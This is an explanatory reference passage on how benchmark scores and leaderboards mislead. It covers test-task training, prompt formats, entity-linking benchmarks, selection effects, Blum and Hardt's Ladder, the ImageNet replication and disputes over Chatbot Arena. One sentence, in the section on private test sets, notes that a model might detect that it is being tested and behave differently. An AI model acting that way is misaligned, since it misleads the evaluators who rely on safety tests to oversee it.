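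Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. They liken this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban such training, and other athletes adopted it. Once the models had received the same task-specific training, the Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 families, which had seemed very different in quality, performed about equally for the same amount of computation.

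Language models trained with more computation still scored clearly higher after the adjustment, so the tests could still distinguish better models from worse ones when training was equal. Equal training could hide real differences in other cases, as fine-tuning on AIDA may have done for the versions of Févry's system.

A more practical objection is that outsiders can make this adjustment only for models they can fine-tune, which excludes many commercial ones. The adjusted score shows how good a model is after preparation, which is useful to a developer who plans to fine-tune it. The unadjusted score is more relevant to somebody who will use the model as it comes. The study covers models from 2024 and earlier, and does not show how large the effect is for current ones.

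### Prompts and answer formats

The choice of format can also make published scores for the same model differ. In *OLMES*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) collected ARC Challenge scores from several sources, including Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and the documentation for Meta's Llama 3.

| Model | Hugging Face (cloze) | Meta (multiple choice) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.4 | 67.6 |
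| Llama 3 8B | 60.2 | 78.6 |

Both sources used the same test with 25 solved examples in the prompt. The two models score about the same in the first column but differ by 11 points in the second. Taking Llama 2's score from one column and Llama 3's from the other could make Llama 2 look seven points better.

Even within the cloze format, the evaluator has to decide how to compare answers of different lengths, since longer ones tend to be less probable. Suppose the question is what the Earth's core mainly consists of, and a model gives "iron" a log-probability of −3 and "basalt" −4 (invented figures). "Iron" has the higher score, so it counts as the model's answer. Dividing by the number of characters, including the space before the word, gives −0.60 for "iron" and −0.57 for "basalt", so the model's answer becomes "basalt", which is wrong. Other evaluators divide by the number of tokens, or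 correct for how probable the answer would be without the question.

Gu and colleagues created the OLMES standard to settle such choices for ten multiple-choice tests. For each test, it prescribes the exact wording of the prompt, five hand-picked examples, and one way of comparing answers. Evaluators must run each test in both multiple-choice and cloze format and report the better score, because weak models do no better than chance when they have to answer with a letter, and the cloze format greatly understates the ability of strong models. Llama 3 70B, for example, scores 93.7 on ARC Challenge in multiple choice and 69.0 in cloze.

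Models evidently learn the formats at different times. Gu and colleagues found that one 7-billion-parameter model started to handle multiple choice after about 400 billion tokens. The model examined in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) could complete a sentence with a fact after 70,000 training steps, handle multiple choice after 99,000, and handle a negated form of multiple choice after 868,000.

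OLMES makes scores reproducible, but it does not remove the effect of training on the test task. It takes the better of a model's multiple-choice and cloze scores, which preserves any advantage the model gained from training on multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues prefer the cloze format for small models if the aim is to test knowledge, while Gu and colleagues consider multiple choice more realistic for models that can handle it. Both views are reasonable, and reporting the two scores separately would let readers choose.

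The OLMES standard, developed by the institute Ai2, covers base models and multiple-choice questions, but not tasks in which a model writes a longer answer or reasons before answering. Ai2's newer set of tools, *olmo-eval*, builds on OLMES and is meant to make adding new tests easier.

Entity linking with language models has no comparable standard. The developers of DeepEL changed ChatEL's prompt so that the model answered with a number, which they report changed its results significantly. They also took some of ChatEL's scores from the original paper, so their 2.6-point lead is partly based on scores from two different prompts. Missing candidate lists also make comparison harder, and Noullet and colleagues found only one earlier language-model-based system whose developers had released theirs.

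### Fresh and private test sets

Texts written after a model's training ended cannot have been in its training data. For entity linking, an evaluator could collect this month's news and have annotators link the names, as Shavarani and Sarkar did with Reuters articles from 2020. That set was newer than the training data of the systems of its time, but it has been public for years, so a language model trained today may have been trained on it.

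A model may do worse on recent news because it never memorised the answers, or because the people and events are new to it. An evaluator can partly distinguish these causes by scoring names that were in Wikipedia before training ended separately from names that were not. If the model also does worse on the older names, new entities don't fully explain the drop, though the articles could still be harder for other reasons.

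Keeping the answers private, as KILT's organisers do, avoids having to replace a test every few months. This works less well if the model runs on a company's computers, because the evaluator has to send the company the questions. To limit the exposure of their rewritten articles, Noullet and colleagues put only one of five versions into the dataset, but they also published the other four.

Even a private test can give misleading results if a model detects from the prompt that it is being tested and behaves differently. This is a greater concern for safety tests than for tests of name linking, where there is no obvious reason for a model's answers to change.

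## How leaderboards distort comparison

Most people come across benchmark scores on a leaderboard, a public table that ranks systems by score. The confounders that affect the individual scores also affect the ranking, and collecting and ranking the scores causes further problems.

### Unlike scores in one column

Codesota's *Entity Linking*, a live leaderboard, ranks three systems on AIDA-CoNLL under the heading "micro_f1". It has no column for the task, the training data or the candidate list. It also dates all three results 2026, although the developers published the systems between 2020 and 2023. Comparing the scores with those in the original papers gives this picture:

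| System | Score on Codesota | Likely origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GENRE | 93.3 | disambiguation on AIDA-B, with AIDA training articles and the Ganea and Hofmann list |
| SpEL (large) | 92.7 | unclear; its best published AIDA-B score is 88.6, for end-to-end linking |
| ReFinED | 86.6 | unclear; its published disambiguation scores on AIDA-B are 87.5, 88.2 and 93.9, depending on the training data |

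SpEL's score may come from AIDA-CoNLL's development articles instead of its test articles, since another leaderboard, Wizwand's *Entity Linking*, lists the same model at 92.9 on the development articles.

The order is misleading too. Codesota ranks GENRE first, but SpEL and ReFinED each beat it when both systems do the same task. SpEL does so in end-to-end linking, even when neither system uses a candidate list, and ReFinED does so in disambiguation once both have trained on the AIDA articles.

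Other leaderboards avoid some of these faults. OpenCodePapers' *Entity Disambiguation on AIDA-CoNLL* covers only disambiguation, but its table of 20 results has no column for the candidate list. It places a 2016 system by Yamada and colleagues, at 93.1, just below GENRE. Wizwand's *Named Entity Disambiguation* has what appears to be the same Yamada result in a separate row for the Pershina list, so GENRE and Yamada's system probably used different lists. Wizwand's separation is incomplete, because the top result in its general AIDA row, 95.9 by Yang and colleagues, also depended on the Pershina list. NLP-progress' *Entity Linking* has separate tables for disambiguation and end-to-end linking and explains its measures, but it leaves out candidate lists, and its newest AIDA result is from 2021.

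The original papers often contain information that leaderboards leave out. Xiao and colleagues, for example, marked the scores of AIDA-trained rivals as not comparable, but anyone who copies only the numbers into a leaderboard loses that mark.

### The luckiest of twenty systems

Suppose 20 systems all have a true accuracy of 80%, and an organiser tests them on 1,000 items. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.26 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the winner's expected advantage is:

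1.87 × 1.26 = 2.4 points

If every system had an expected score of 80%, the leaderboard would still show a winner at about 82.4%. On a new test, the winner's expected score would again be 80%.

This assumes that the systems make independent errors, which is unlikely when they all answer the same items. If the test happens to contain many hard items, all 20 scores drop together, which doesn't change which system comes first. Only the luck that differs between systems helps the winner. If ρ is the correlation between two systems' results on the same items, the expected advantage shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ).

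| Number of equally good systems | Winner's advantage, independent errors | Winner's advantage, ρ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.5 points | 1.0 points |
| 20 | 2.4 points | 1.7 points |
| 100 | 3.2 points | 2.2 points |

Real submissions can resemble each other closely. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) examined a machine learning contest on Kaggle in which participants predicted the quality of photos. Across 20 random splits of the test data, the scores of the top 50 submissions mostly rose and fell together. Blum and Hardt concluded that the best submissions failed on roughly the same photos.

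If 20 systems were all 95% accurate on AIDA-B and made independent errors, the highest score would be expected to exceed 95% by 0.6 points through chance alone, which is more than the 0.4 points between LUKE and Févry's system. In practice, the systems on a leaderboard differ in quality, so the winner is often both better and lucky. The same calculation applies when a developer tests 20 versions of one system and publishes only the best result, but readers then don't know about the other 19.

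### How repeated testing leaks the answers

In the calculation above, the systems existed before the test. Developers more often look at a score, change the system and test again. They keep the changes that raised the score, and some of those suit only the items in this test.

Blum and Hardt demonstrate the problem with a participant who learns nothing from the data. The test has hidden yes-or-no answers, and the participant does the following:

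1. Submit many lists of random answers and note their scores.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%.
3. For each item, submit the answer that most of the remaining lists give.

Each remaining list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these advantages. With 4,000 items and 400 random lists, the final submission would score about 57% by a rough calculation, but only 50% on new items.

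Kaggle uses one part of its hidden data for the public leaderboard and another for the final ranking, and it limits how often participants can submit. These measures protect the final ranking, but scores on the public leaderboard can still become inflated.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reveals less to the participant. The organiser sets a step size, for example one percentage point, and treats each submission like this:

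1. Calculate its error rate on the hidden answers.
2. Compare this with the participant's best published error rate.
3. If the new rate is lower by more than one step, publish it, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise, show the old published rate again.

Here is an invented series of submissions with a step of one point:

| Submission | True error on the test | Must be below | Published error |
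| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20.3% | – | 20% |
| 2 | 19.6% | 19% | 20% |
| 3 | 19.1% | 19% | 20% |
| 4 | 18.7% | 19% | 19% |
| 5 | 18.2% | 18% | 19% |
| 6 | 17.6% | 18% | 18% |

The participant never learns that the third submission did slightly better than the second, so they cannot collect such small differences the way the random guesser did. The published rate can also improve only about as many times as there are steps between 100% and zero, which limits how much information about the answers can leak in total.

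For k submissions and n test items, Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's worst error scales roughly as the cube root of (log k)/n. Under the attack above, the error of Kaggle's public leaderboard grows as √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies Kaggle's error by ten and the Ladder's bound by about 1.3. The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score so far, not the score of every submission. Blum and Hardt chose this weaker goal because earlier work had proved the stronger one computationally intractable.

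Choosing the step size in advance is difficult, so they also designed a version that sets it automatically. This version compares a new submission with the previous best item by item, and publishes the new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference. They ran it on the 1,785 valid submissions to the photo contest. The ranking hardly changed, because participants had overfitted little. After correction for multiple comparisons, only two of the next nine submissions differed significantly from the top one.

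The Ladder needs hidden test answers. AIDA-B's answers aren't hidden, so anyone can score any number of versions of a system on their own computer. Even when the answers are hidden, a participant can open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### A second ImageNet test

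Researchers had tested image classifiers on the same ImageNet photos for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test to measure how much damage this reuse had done. Crowd workers selected its 10,000 photos under the original instructions, from the same website and period as the originals.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
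| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models' ranking hardly changed. The models that changed places near the top had scores too close to tell apart.

Recht and colleagues considered three causes for the drop: chance, overfitting to the old photos, and a harder new test. Chance could move a score on 10,000 photos by only about one point either way, which is too little to explain the drop. If overfitting were the cause, the newest models should have lost most, because their developers had the most old scores to learn from. But the newer PNASNet's lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points on the old test to 28.2 on the new one. That leaves a harder test, and Recht and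 colleagues almost restored the old scores by using only the easiest of their new photos. A second experiment with CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, gave similar results.

Hardt has since generalised this in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. He argues that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks because they carry over from one dataset to another, while scores do not. One of his examples is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images built to differ from ImageNet as much as possible in everything but size. The main ImageNet-era models, when retrained on ImageNot, ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

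Newer benchmarks for language models provide some evidence that leaderboards distort comparison. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compares a ranking of 25 entries on public tasks with one on held-out tasks. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) is 0.87, so roughly 20 of the 300 pairs change order. In *K-Bench* (2026), three language models judged 1,602 runs and put them in nearly the same order, but their average scores differed by up to one point.

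Entity linking shows that a ranking may not carry over to a new test set. The Reuters articles from 2020 are in effect a second AIDA-B, and Ong and colleagues ran eight published linkers, as released, on both sets. Feng's system dropped from first place to sixth and the linker of De Cao, Aziz and Titov from second to last, while GENRE rose from fifth to first. The Spearman rank correlation between the two orders is −0.14, so the old ranking did not predict the new one. Several of the linkers relied on candidate lists that suited the news of 1996, whereas ImageNet's competitors mostly trained on the same photos and chose from the same categories.

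Hardt names two exceptions: language models that have been prepared for a test to different degrees, and benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking. In the second case, adding weak models can change the order at the top. Suppose an organiser ranks models by their average rank over three tests. Model A beats Model B on the first two and loses on the third, so A leads. Two weak models then join. They take the last two places on the first two tests but finish between B and A on the third. A's average rank is now (1 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 2 and B's is still (2 + 2 + 1) / 3 ≈ 1.7, so B leads even though neither model has changed.

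### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which started as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, has no fixed test set to leak. A user writes a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model, Bradley–Terry, turns the votes into scores such that:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

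A lead of 100 points means that users prefer the model 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points means 52%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that some companies had better access to this leaderboard than others. They analysed data on 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 providers from January 2024 to April 2025, and collected another 5,800 battles to identify unreleased models. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

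"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that companies could test several private versions of a model at once and publish only the score of the version they released. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The paper found no private versions from academic laboratories. Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result, as it did for the 20 equal systems.

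To measure this, the team secretly entered the same Cohere model twice. The two entries scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The identical entries had margins of error of about 21 points either way, which corresponds to a standard error of about 11. With that much noise, the highest score among 27 identical entries would be about 20 points too high on average. The paper's own simulations give larger gains, but they are inconsistent, with about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

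Companies also received very different amounts of data. Google and OpenAI each got around a fifth of all the prompts and votes. The leaderboard showed some companies' models in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the start-up Reka never got above 3.3%. This data can help developers train for the test. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They also counted 205 models that had practically stopped appearing in battles. The operators had officially listed only 47 of these as retired.

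The operators, now a company called Arena, disputed much of this:

- They said the simulated gains depended on an arbitrary amount of variation between versions. By their own estimate, testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and new votes gradually remove the gain.
- The two scores of the identical model were within the margin of error.
- Any provider could test private versions, under a policy public since March 2024, and Cohere itself had tested nine in 2025.
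- ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and a language model as its judge, so gains there do not establish gains on the real leaderboard.
- Open models made up 40.9% of the data, not 8.8%.

The last point is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from models with only public weights (29.7%). Together these make 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

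Arena is right that the simulation is weak evidence for the size of the effect, and that a company that finds a truly better version through testing deserves the higher score. But the overlapping margins don't refute the experiment with identical models, because both sides agree that the 17-point difference was noise, and a company can exploit noise by picking the best of many scores. Although everyone was allowed to test, laboratories did not do so equally, and smaller ones may not have known they could.

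The model ranked on a leaderboard may also differ from the one released. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference. They added the public version to the leaderboard and changed their rules.

By late October 2026, Arena had adopted some of the critics' recommendations, according to its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

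| Recommendation | Policy in October 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | no; Arena shares the results of unreleased models privately with the provider |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | no fixed limit |
| Remove equal shares of proprietary and open models | no such rule |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | no; public models typically have equal chances, with adjustments |
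| List all removed models | yes |

Arena now also marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes after its release. This directly addresses the selection effect if the new votes outweigh the old ones, but the policy doesn't specify how many are enough. The version of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allowed Arena to sample new and leading models more often. The October text no longer mentions this, though it keeps a general exception for "overall user experience".

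Arena sells detailed evaluations to businesses and to the laboratories whose models it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this service has annualised revenue of $100 million. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to a Chinese news report, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026). In the same report, Arena describes itself as taking on the role of a neutral third party. Its sales give it a financial reason to keep its customers satisfied, but they are not evidence that customers get better ranks.

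### Costs and tasks that a ranking leaves out

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, argue that NLP leaderboards have helped make models more accurate at the expense of efficiency, fairness and robustness. A developer moves up the leaderboard by adding half a point of accuracy, even if the model then costs ten times as much to run, but not by halving the running cost.

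They propose that leaderboards require figures on such costs, so that users can rank the systems by their own needs. For example, of the three systems that Milich and Akbik retrained on ZELDA, GENRE averaged 77.2 and needed 32 processor hours per pass over the training data, while Févry's system averaged 72.7 and needed 2.5. Choosing Févry's system therefore saves about 6.6 hours for each point of accuracy lost. A user who wants to save at least 10 hours per point should choose GENRE, while one who would accept 5 should choose Févry's system.

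The choice of tasks also affects which system ranks first. VERBALIZED leads on the average of ZELDA's nine test sets, but FusionED has the higher average in 19 of the 84 possible selections of three test sets. A developer could use any of those 19 to present FusionED as the better system. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) examines the same problem in several popular collections of tests, including SuperGLUE for language and VTAB for images.

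These incentives are strong because, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes, the justification for a new algorithm now rests largely on beating the best previous score. An idea that makes systems cheaper or easier to understand without raising the score is harder to publish.

### Why the field keeps using them

Hardt accepts most of the criticism but still thinks benchmarks have worked, since competition over ImageNet accompanied the rise of deep learning. Recht's experiment is good evidence that the progress was real, because the gains carried over to photos that no developer had tuned a model on.

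Leaderboards also give scattered groups a shared goal. Without AIDA-B, each group working on entity linking might have tested on its own articles, and the differences described in this reference would have been much harder to detect. Claims are easy to check when the test and the scoring program are public, and an unknown group can show that its system is good. A newcomer can find the main systems, papers and code in one place, which is a large part of what NLP-progress offers.

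### Better rules for leaderboards

The simplest way to improve a leaderboard is to add columns for the setup and leave out results that lack this information. Milich and Akbik's survey provides it for AIDA-B. All the scores below are for disambiguation. EXTEND is a 2022 system by Barba and colleagues, and KBED is by Ayoola and colleagues.

| System | Candidate list | AIDA training articles | Entity vocabulary | Score |
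| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LUKE | Pershina | yes | 128,000 | 97.1 |
| LUKE | Ganea and Hofmann | yes | 128,000 | 95.0 |
| GENRE | Ganea and Hofmann | yes | 1.5 million | 93.3 |
| EXTEND | Ganea and Hofmann | yes | 1.5 million | 92.6 |
| GENRE | none | yes | 1.5 million | 91.2 |
| LUKE | Ganea and Hofmann | no | 128,000 | 92.4 |
| KBED | Ganea and Hofmann | no | 6.2 million | 90.4 |
| GENRE | Ganea and Hofmann | no | 1.5 million | 89.3 |

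GENRE and EXTEND match in every column of the table, and they trained on the same number of Wikipedia snippets from the same month. No other two systems in the table match this closely. The 0.7-point difference between GENRE and EXTEND could still come from the language model, the tuning or chance, but not from the vocabulary or the candidate list.

On its submission page, *aida-conll*, Codesota asks for a public model, a script that reproduces the score and a declared evaluation environment. Such rules would have prevented the untraceable scores on its own leaderboard. They make a score reproducible but not comparable, because a reader would have to search the script for the candidate list it loads.

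To reduce the distortion from selection and reuse, the organiser has to control access to the test. It would help to hide the answers, limit each team's submissions and base the final ranking on data for which nobody has received scores. The Ladder could replace or supplement the submission limit. Publishing the number of versions each team tested would let readers estimate how much of a lead is luck. Organisers could also give tied ranks to systems whose scores don't differ significantly in a paired test. In the photo contest, this would have tied most of the top ten with the winner.

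When a test is hidden, outsiders can no longer inspect its questions for errors like those in AIDA-B. They also have to trust the organisation that holds the test. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses this risk for companies that curate private evaluations. One compromise is to publish part of the test, hide the rest and report a ranking for each part. A team that does much better on the public part than on the hidden part has probably fitted its system to the public questions.

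Before opening a leaderboard for a benchmark with many tasks, organisers can check how easily a developer could take first place by training on a few of them. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) does this for MMLU and BBH, another collection of language model tests, by calculating the smallest number of datasets that a given model would have to train on to come first. Organisers could use the same calculation to compare ways of combining the scores, such as the mean and the median.
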